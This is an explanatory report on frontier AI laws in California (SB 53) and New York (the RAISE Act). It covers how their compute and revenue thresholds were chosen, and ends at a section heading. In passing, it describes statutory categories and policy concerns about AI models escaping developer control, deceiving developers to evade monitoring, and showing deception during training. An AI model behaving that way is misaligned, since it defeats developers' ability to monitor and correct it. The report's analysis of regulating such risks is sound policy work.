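# Revenue Thresholds in Frontier AI Laws as a Hedge Against Mistaken Compute Forecasts

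## What the compute test and the revenue test require

California and New York have each enacted a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then on March 27, 2026 signed amendments that replaced most of its contents with language close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

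Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

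A company's duties under these laws depend on two tests. The compute test is whether it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The revenue test is whether the company and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that passes only the compute test has light duties, which become heavy if it also passes the revenue test.

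The number of operations in the compute test depends on a forecast. Legislators choose it in one year, and it then applies to models that companies build in later years, perhaps by different methods. If the forecast is wrong, the threshold will be too high or too low. A revenue test might limit the damage, though people disagree about whether it does. Neither statute gives this as the purpose of the revenue test. The findings in SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is a different aim.

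### Counting operations

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A computer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP).

The compute threshold, 10^26 operations, is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need 10^11 seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to reach it. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would need about 116 days. A developer can also estimate the total from the model's design. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, provided every weight is used to process every token. By that rule,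 a model with a trillion weights crosses 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens.

This total is easy to confuse with a speed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from the month it passed, mistakenly describes the threshold in an earlier bill as floating-point operations "per second", which measures how fast the hardware runs. The legal test does not depend on speed, so a slow cluster running for two years can reach the same total as a fast one running for two months.

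The compute test counts training operations, although the worry is about what a model can do. The committee explains that progress in AI has come mostly from putting more resources into training, so the frontier models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most computation to train. An operation count is also more practical than a capability test, because a developer can work it out before training starts, while dangerous capabilities may only show up once the model exists.

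Still, compute measures what went into a model, and it can become a less reliable guide to what the model can do. The committee noted that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute than before, and compute alone may stop being the best proxy. The 10^26 threshold is also a policy choice rather than a natural cutoff. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the regulator consider other measures such as the number of users.

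### Who counts as a frontier developer

The compute test relies on a chain of definitions, worded identically in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The first defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A system that is trained only on card transactions and only flags fraud would almost certainly not meet this definition, however much compute went into it.

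A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards the model, for instance for solving a problem correctly. So a lab that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, although neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

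A frontier developer is a person, which legally includes a company, that has trained or "initiated the training of" a frontier model. Intended compute counts, so a lab that starts a run planning to pass 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, months before it has a finished model.

When a company fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, the compute from the original training run counts towards the model's total. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which most naturally means that the company's own computation has to reach the threshold. A company that did only a light fine-tune would then fall outside the law.

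The original developer's position after such a change is less clear. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked legislators to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text of SB 53 does not include that statement. New York's act partly addresses the issue by leaving a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

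### The $500 million line

Both statutes define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Gross revenues are what a company takes in before it subtracts costs, so a lab can lose billions a year and still meet the revenue test. Neither act defines the term further or limits it to revenue from AI or from within the state, so income from advertising, cloud storage or mortgages counts in full. Ordinary accounting treats money from investors as capital, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing has no revenue.

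An affiliate is any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. This prevents a big corporation from avoiding the revenue test by housing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales of its own. For some labs, the result will depend on the meaning of "control", which the acts don't define. A parent that owns 90% of a lab surely controls it, but it is unclear whether a technology company with a large minority stake and a long supply contract does.

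Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a developer's status is fixed for twelve months at a time. Suppose a lab takes in $300 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027. It stays below the threshold for all of 2027, even after its sales for that year pass $500 million. On January 1, 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer, and neither text gives it a grace period. If its revenue later falls to $400 million for a year, it stops being a large frontier developer the following January, even if it still runs the same models.

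A large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so a company has to meet both the compute test and the revenue test to fall into the heavier tier. The revenue test can therefore remove companies from that tier, but it can't add any that the compute test missed. If 10^26 turns out to be too low and covers unremarkable models, the revenue test keeps the smaller firms that make them out of the heavier tier. It doesn't help if 10^26 turns out to be too high and dangerous models fall below it.

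Both thresholds can change, though in California only through new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", which is the closest the statute comes to explaining whom the revenue test is meant to cover. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Neither test is especially easy for outsiders to verify, because a private lab does not have to publish its accounts or training logs.

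### Two tiers of duties

The two statutes allocate the duties as follows.

| Duty | Who owes it in California | New York's version |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model (release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, website, a way to make contact) | All frontier developers | Same |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers, within 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
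| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Same |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report dangers, and notify them of their rights | All frontier developers | No equivalent |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework ("frontier AI framework"), and review it yearly | Large frontier developers only | Same |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators to the transparency report | Large frontier developers only | Same |
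| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, by default every three months | Large frontier developers only; the developer may set another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers only; the state must agree to another schedule |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Large frontier developers only | No equivalent |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No equivalent | Large frontier developers only |
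| Civil penalty | Large frontier developers only: up to $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers only: up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The lighter tier requires very little. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report contains roughly what a product page would, and nothing about danger. The substantive requirements are in the safety framework, where a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights against theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. Neither law sets a standard that the framework must meet, so the developer writes its own rules, but breaking them is a violation.

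The incident reporting requirement covers only some safety failures. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, and that harm can be property damage alone if it exceeds $1 billion. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

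California's penalty provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines. New York's provision, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), is also limited to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but does not face these fines. Under California's separate whistleblower rules, however, courts can issue injunctions against any frontier developer and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

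Several professional summaries misstate which developers these provisions cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists New York's fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, and puts the revenue threshold at "$500 million or greater" where the statute has "in excess of". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* applies the duty to publish summaries of risk assessments to every frontier developer. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the same organization, does the same with the anonymous channel. The statutory text limits the fines, the summaries and the anonymous channel to large frontier developers.

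New York's act also differs from California's in ways that have little to do with the tiers. Its 72-hour clock can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, though the act gives it no express power to change the 10^26 or $500 million figures. The codified law, as reproduced by the New York State Senate, also lets the office impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing. The penalty clause refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.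 The drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

### Four invented firms

Suppose a lab that sells a popular chatbot took in $3 billion last year and has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It passes both tests, so it is a large frontier developer and must meet every requirement in the table.

A second lab has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on investors' money and has not sold anything yet. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, even if its model is as capable as the chatbot company's. It must report incidents and, in California, let its safety staff raise concerns. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model, which under both acts means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. If the lab keeps the model in-house, it doesn't have to publish anything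 about it, and the state may never learn that it exists. If a corporation with $10 billion in revenue buys a controlling stake in the lab, the corporation becomes an affiliate and its revenue counts, so on the natural reading of the text the lab immediately becomes a large frontier developer.

A bank with $20 billion in revenue might license a frontier model and build a customer-service assistant on it. Its revenue would be forty times the threshold, but it would have no obligations under either law because it has not trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms this reading for New York, stating that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

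A rival bank of the same size plans to train its own general-purpose model from scratch, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. None of its income comes from AI, but its loan interest and card fees count towards the $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer from the day the run begins, with the same duties as the chatbot company. If it had planned a run half that size, it would have none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

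## How the revenue test entered the California and New York laws

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047 of 2024, and New York's original RAISE Act both used thresholds based on a developer's spending on computing power rather than its revenue. The July 8, 2025 draft of California's SB 53 had neither a spending threshold nor a revenue threshold. California's legislators added a revenue threshold later that month and raised it in September, and New York adopted the raised threshold in 2026.

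| Version | Compute | Money | Who could change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million of computing for the model | A state agency for the operations, from 2027; only the legislature for the dollars |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or distilled from such a model | More than $100 million of computing for the model ($5 million if distilled), and more than $100 million in total for the developer | The legislature |
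| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, July 16, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue above $100 million | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, September 2025 (enacted) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue of developer and affiliates above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | The legislature |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | The legislature |

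### SB 1047 and the price of computing

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 was much more demanding, so it mattered a great deal which developers it covered. It would have required them to build in a way to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

At first SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it cost. In June 2024 Wiener added the condition that the training must also cost at least $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, as reported in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also quotes him as saying that the bill would focus on well-resourced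 developers and put no new burdens on startups.

Wiener's explanation was about startups, but they could only have fallen under the law if computing became cheaper. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) estimated that July that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so the compute and cost tests then set about the same threshold. No existing model passed it, since the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25 operations. If the price fell by 90%, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $10 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. The cost test would exempt that startup, which a compute test alone would cover.

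If one operation costs *p* dollars, SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than both 10^26 operations and 10^8/*p* operations, the number that $100 million buys. The two are equal at a price of 10^-18 dollars per operation. Below that price only the dollar threshold matters, and each further fall in price lets developers use more compute to train a model without the law covering it.

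The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the amendment in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that year. He cited a rough estimate made a few months earlier by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which put the price at $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips. At the lower price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model could exceed the compute threshold by 40% without being covered. The strongest uncovered models would improve as compute prices fell and as developers learned to get more capability out of each operation. He thought the amendment would therefore make the law weaker over time, although it had originally been set to grow stricter.

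The cost test removed the need to predict when small firms could afford 10^26 operations, but it relied on another prediction, that models costing less than $100 million to train would stay reasonably safe.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) priced the computation using the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud rates at the start of training. A company with its own chips would have used the same rates as one that rented, and both could have worked out their status under the act before starting.

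Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold by regulation from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that only new legislation could alter the dollar threshold, and cited this as evidence that the bill was not onerous. An August amendment gave similar protection to people who fine-tune an existing model. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who fine-tuned a model using computing worth less than $10 million would have no obligations, and no agency could lower that figure.

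The dollar figures thus gave small firms a protection that a regulator could not remove. But that protection depended on the cost of training a model rather than the firm's income. A startup with no sales that spent $150 million of its investors' money on one training run above 10^26 operations would have had to meet every duty in the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill.

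### SB 53 gains a revenue test

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before Wiener added duties for AI developers. His July 8 draft defined a "large developer" as a person who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the draft had no dollar threshold, unlike similar proposals such as the RAISE Act.

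Wiener and his allies thought the compute threshold in the July 8 draft already limited the bill to wealthy developers and spared small companies. One of the draft's findings stated that the threshold captured only highly resourced developers that were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on foundation models. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators in a joint letter that smaller companies would bear no burden.

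This assumption became an explicit requirement at the July 16 hearing. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described amendments that Wiener had accepted. To count as a large developer, a developer would now also need gross revenues above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The committee wrote in its synopsis that the purpose was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

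In the same analysis, the committee also presented the revenue test as a response to two concerns raised by the Working Group. The Working Group had concluded that training compute works best as an initial filter for finding, with little effort, companies that may deserve closer scrutiny. It had also urged policymakers to watch for rapid changes in how companies allocate compute.

This is the closest the committee came to justifying the revenue test by uncertainty about AI's future, but it fell well short of doing so. If compute predicts danger poorly, the natural remedy is a measure that predicts it better, and the committee did not claim that revenue does. The Working Group's report had advised against thresholds based on developer size. The committee ended its explanation by returning to startups, saying that the change would confine the bill to major developers.

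The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would be regulated by the bill. The committee cited Anthropic's July 7 proposal for transparency rules, which mentioned such a threshold. The bill's July text applied the figure to the developer's own revenue and did not mention affiliates, so a lab with no sales of its own could have stayed outside the law even if a large corporation owned it.

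The committee also appears to have deleted the finding about highly resourced developers, since its draft re-letters the findings that follow. It did not explain the deletion, but the finding had become unnecessary because, with a $100 million revenue requirement, the legislature no longer had to assume that only wealthy companies would reach 10^26 operations.

Wiener said in his statement that companies at the compute threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. In July 2025, the revenue test could therefore help only a lab with very large investments and small sales. An ordinary startup would need it only later, if 10^26 operations became much cheaper. This is a good reason to think that the test works as a hedge against a bad forecast, but it is an inference from the price of computing. The argument does not appear in Wiener's statement or the committee's explanation.

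### The Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer"

The July bill did provide for mistaken forecasts. It allowed the Attorney General to rewrite the definition of a large developer by regulation to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature, first by January 1, 2027 and then every year.

The committee defended the Attorney General's power by arguing that more efficient training could let developers build dangerous models with less compute. The Attorney General could then introduce thresholds based on capabilities or monetary resources. MultiState also thought the power would let the regulation evolve with the technology, while giving the Attorney General "a ton of power" over developers.

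The revenue test was provisional in the July 16 text. The definition, with its two conditions, applied only until the Attorney General replaced it. If 10^26 operations or $100 million proved to be a poor choice, the Attorney General could have changed it without a new act.

This power was limited, because the definition always had to target well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the legislature with a proposal for dealing with them. The Attorney General could not add them to the definition without new legislation, and so could not have used this power to correct under-coverage when the dangerous developer was a small one.

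The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the arrangement, arguing that the Attorney General should not have unchecked authority to decide who fell under the law. They also objected to the limit, saying that a flexible law should respond to evidence about dangerous small developers as readily as to evidence about large ones.

In the same letter, the groups raised the forecasting problem more directly than the bill's supporters did. They warned that a threshold measured in operations could soon become obsolete and force the legislature to change the law again. They wanted the law to focus on models' capabilities and risks. They did not suggest a revenue test, and they cautioned against returning to SB 1047's cost test.

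The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, complained that SB 53 used a $100 million compute-cost threshold and ignored the changing cost of computing. The July bill had no such threshold, so the group may have been describing an earlier draft or SB 1047. Either way, its objection to a spending test does not apply to a revenue test, because revenue has no direct link to the price of chips.

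### How $100 million became $500 million

Wiener amended SB 53 again on September 5. For a hearing six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The list includes the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and the removal of the Attorney General's rulemaking power. An annual review that can only recommend changes to the legislature replaced that power. The amendments also dropped the independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

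Under the July 16 text, a developer had either all the duties or none. The September text changed the revenue figure and created the two tiers that are now law. Among labs that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, one with $50 million in revenue went from no duties to light ones, and one with $300 million went from full duties to light ones. A lab with $700 million stayed in the heavier group, although that group's duties became weaker.

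The September text also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a subsidiary with little revenue of its own can still meet the revenue test. It limits the duties to models above the compute threshold. Under the July text, the duties of a company that passed both tests extended to its foundation models more generally, and the company had to explain in its safety protocol how it excluded any that posed no material catastrophic risk.

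The committee did not explain why the figure was raised to $500 million in particular, or name anyone who had asked for the increase. The written objections don't explain the increase either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups were still objecting in September that the bill focused on the developer's size instead of the model's risk. They argued that small firms could build risky models too, and a higher threshold excludes more of those firms from the heavier tier. The change may have satisfied companies that negotiated in private, but the published letters show only that the trade groups' main objection remained.

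There may not be much more to find about how the revenue test entered the California bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* investigated late changes to a different part of the bill. Wiener said in a November interview with the outlet that he could not recall key details of those changes. A committee also withheld any records of its direct communication with him or his staff, under an exemption that allowed but did not require this.

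Wiener's official statements do not explain the $500 million threshold. The statement the committee printed for the September 11 hearing listed the bill's main requirements but did not mention revenue. A day later, for the Senate's final consideration of the bill, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) printed a statement that still used the July wording. It also omitted revenue, and described a law that applied to every company above 10^26 operations and that the Attorney General could adjust. Elsewhere in the Senate document, legislative staff described the two tiers correctly.

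Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave two reasons for treating companies differently by size in a letter that the committee quoted in September. It argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and that they should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first reason is both a claim about risk and a prediction about which companies will build powerful models. It goes further than the committee's own explanation, which was about burdens.

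In September, the committee repeated its July warning that dangerous models might come to need less compute. It used the warning to explain the annual review, whereas in July it had used it to explain the Attorney General's power. The committee did not tie the warning to the revenue test in either analysis. The legislature had meanwhile made the revenue test permanent by removing the Attorney General's power to replace it.

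### New York switches from spending to revenue

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before SB 53 acquired its revenue test. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which, like SB 1047, based its thresholds partly on spending. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A large developer was a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models "in aggregate". Because this total was cumulative, a lab could not avoid the threshold by spreading its spending over several years.

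The bill also counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one and the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. It can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a small fraction of the original cost, so a distilled model might be dangerous even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

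Under this clause, a $5 million project was subject to the law only if its developer had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A small firm that distilled somebody else's model once, for $6 million, would not have been a large developer. In practice the clause mostly covered the cheaper models of companies that were already large.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that changes the bill just signed. The amendment, S8828, replaced the spending tests with California's $500 million revenue test and removed the distillation clause. The stated reason was consistency between the states, and Hochul presented the law as building on California's framework and giving both states a common benchmark.

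The switch moved some developers out of the heavier tier and others into it. Under the June 2025 text, a startup with no revenue that spent $150 million training a model above 10^26 operations would have been a large developer, with every duty in the act. Under the amended act it is only a frontier developer, with the light duties. A corporation with $2 billion in revenue might train an equally large model for $60 million because computing has become cheaper. The June text would not have covered it, since the model cost less than $100 million, but the amended act puts it in the heavier tier.

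Coverage under New York's law therefore no longer depends on the price of computing. That may make the law less vulnerable to a bad price forecast, but Hochul justified the change as a way to match California. New York took the $500 million figure from SB 53's September amendments, and the only reason California's committee gave for it was the need to address opposition.

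## The case for regulating large companies rather than models

Officials in California and New York said the revenue test was meant to protect startups, satisfy opponents and align the two states' rules. These aims don't explain why a law about dangerous models should consider the size of the company that trains them. The fullest argument for considering company size appeared on July 7, 2025, a day before the draft of SB 53 that had no revenue test.

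In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for an entity-based trigger, which applies a law based on a feature of the company rather than of a model. Dean Ball is a technology policy writer who had joined the White House's science and technology office by the time the paper came out, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They propose using a company's spending on AI research and development, not its revenue, so only part of their case supports the revenue test that California adopted.

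### Why the company might be the better target

One alternative is to regulate how people use AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules about use also burden people who can do little about the worst dangers. For example, a business that licenses a model would probably never find out if the model had learned during training to deceive people.

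A law could instead regulate models, as SB 1047 would have done, but the features that make a model powerful keep changing. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Much of o1's strength came from the computation it used while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, though their evidence is indirect. They rely on a Microsoft paper's figure of about 100 billion weights, which they warn could be wrong.

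A regulator could keep revising the compute threshold, but it would first have to understand each new training method and settle awkward questions about which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to change more slowly than their models. They estimate that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A trigger that picks out those firms would still work if they switched to an unforeseen training method.

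Some risks also depend more on the company than on any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to train powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage a lab's systems for monitoring its models, or the lab might quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such sabotage. Models can also be riskier in combination. Suppose a lab has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model trained on secret data about them. Testing each model separately could miss what someone could do with both.

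The paper compares AI developers with banks. A failure in one part of a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, so American financial regulation often applies to the whole institution. Drug regulation usually applies to individual products, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer's continuing work, such as monitoring for attacks and controlling who can alter the model.

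Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dangerous abilities would work as the main trigger for regulating a model. Researchers disagree about which abilities are alarming and how to measure them, and the abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for danger, since finding it would bring them under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of the point of regulating now is to learn what the dangers are, so the law has to apply before anyone has demonstrated them.

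They also argue that legislators who aren't AI specialists can follow a company's spending more easily than training methods, and that the threshold should need updating less often. They add that a high threshold would leave small companies alone and let a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on a handful of firms.

The claim about updates is a prediction, and the paper gives no figures on how quickly AI companies' spending has changed. The same few firms could stay at the frontier while budgets across the industry grew fivefold. The threshold would then cover many companies well behind them, and legislators would have to raise it.

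### What a revenue test keeps from the argument

The paper's sample clause would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. "Covered" work means developing or training advanced, general-purpose models on large and varied datasets. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that legislators could change the figure or count only spending on computing power.

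A law based on spending can cover a company sooner than one based on revenue, because a company spends money building a model before it earns any from selling it. Suppose a company plans in January 2027 to spend $2 billion on model development that year, and starts selling the result in 2028. The sample clause covers it from January 2027, before most of the work begins. Under California's test, which uses past revenue, the company would enter the heavier tier in January 2029 at the earliest, assuming it has no other large source of income and its 2028 sales exceed $500 million.

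Spending is also more closely tied than revenue to the activity that worries legislators. A company that puts $1 billion a year into general-purpose models must be a serious AI developer, whereas most large retailers and banks take in $500 million a year without doing any AI research. The argument that a company trigger identifies frontier firms is therefore much stronger for spending than for revenue. California relies on the compute test to identify AI developers, then uses revenue to decide which of them owe the heavier duties.

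This combination also gives up much of the protection against technical change. A pure spending trigger would cover a rich lab that found a way to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, but California's law would not, whatever the lab's revenue. The paper briefly considers hybrid triggers, including one that requires both 10^26 operations and a certain level of annual spending. It suggests that a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step but would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

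The argument about administration applies best to revenue, which may be even easier to administer than spending. Under the sample clause, officials would have to decide whether a project aims at "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition" and how much of a shared data center, or of an engineer's salary, belongs to that project. A company already records its gross revenue for other purposes, and California's test counts all of it, so nobody has to separate AI income from the rest. The argument about sparing small firms also applies if "small" means low sales.

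The examples of stolen algorithms and sabotage support duties that cover the whole company, and legislators can attach those duties to any trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say a law with a compute trigger and company-wide duties would bring many of the benefits they want. The examples are therefore weak evidence for a revenue test in particular.

California and New York adopted some company-wide duties, such as the rules on internal use and California's anonymous channel for safety staff. But the security provisions cover the theft of model weights, not of algorithms, and developers still have to publish a transparency report only when they release a new or substantially modified model. The paper warns against distinguishing such models from others, because developers constantly adjust and combine their models. It suggests that developers report regularly on any new abilities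 they find in any of their systems. The regular summaries that large developers owe both states come closer to this, though they cover only the risks from internal use.

### Split companies and danger behind the frontier

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it ("piercing the veil"). Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies, labor law can treat linked firms as a single employer, and banking regulators apply tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to evade the law would be obvious.

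This reply works for revenue too, and California's affiliate rule already applies it. But a lab could still avoid a revenue trigger by letting an independent distributor sell access to its model and accepting only a modest fee. Most of the customers' money would then count as the revenue of a company that isn't an affiliate. A spending trigger would be harder to avoid this way, because somebody has to pay for the research, and a lab that hands the research to an outsider gives up some control over it.

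The wording of an affiliate rule can also create gaps. Two federal proposals from 2026, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, define an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or has one of two similar relationships with it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a lab directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. The federal drafters probably meant to do the same, and a court might read their text that way, but a company with a lot at stake could plausibly argue for the literal reading.

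The paper treats the other objection as more worrying. Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon. A law that covers only the biggest spenders would then miss many of the developers whose models pose the risk it is aimed at, a problem called under-coverage.

Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the point. They write that entity-based regulation might not be adequate in such a world, and that they do not have "any very good answer" for the models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms built the dangerous systems, a second entity-based law might cover them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They most firmly support investing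 heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defense.

They still think the leading companies would need their own rules. The most advanced models might pose dangers that weaker ones do not, such as sophisticated deception during training, and society would still need to know what those models can do. That is a good reason to regulate the largest developers, but it gives no assurance that other developers are safe. The concession weakens the case for a revenue test more than the case for a spending test, because a revenue test can also miss a frontier developer that has sold little.

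### Triggers in company and federal proposals

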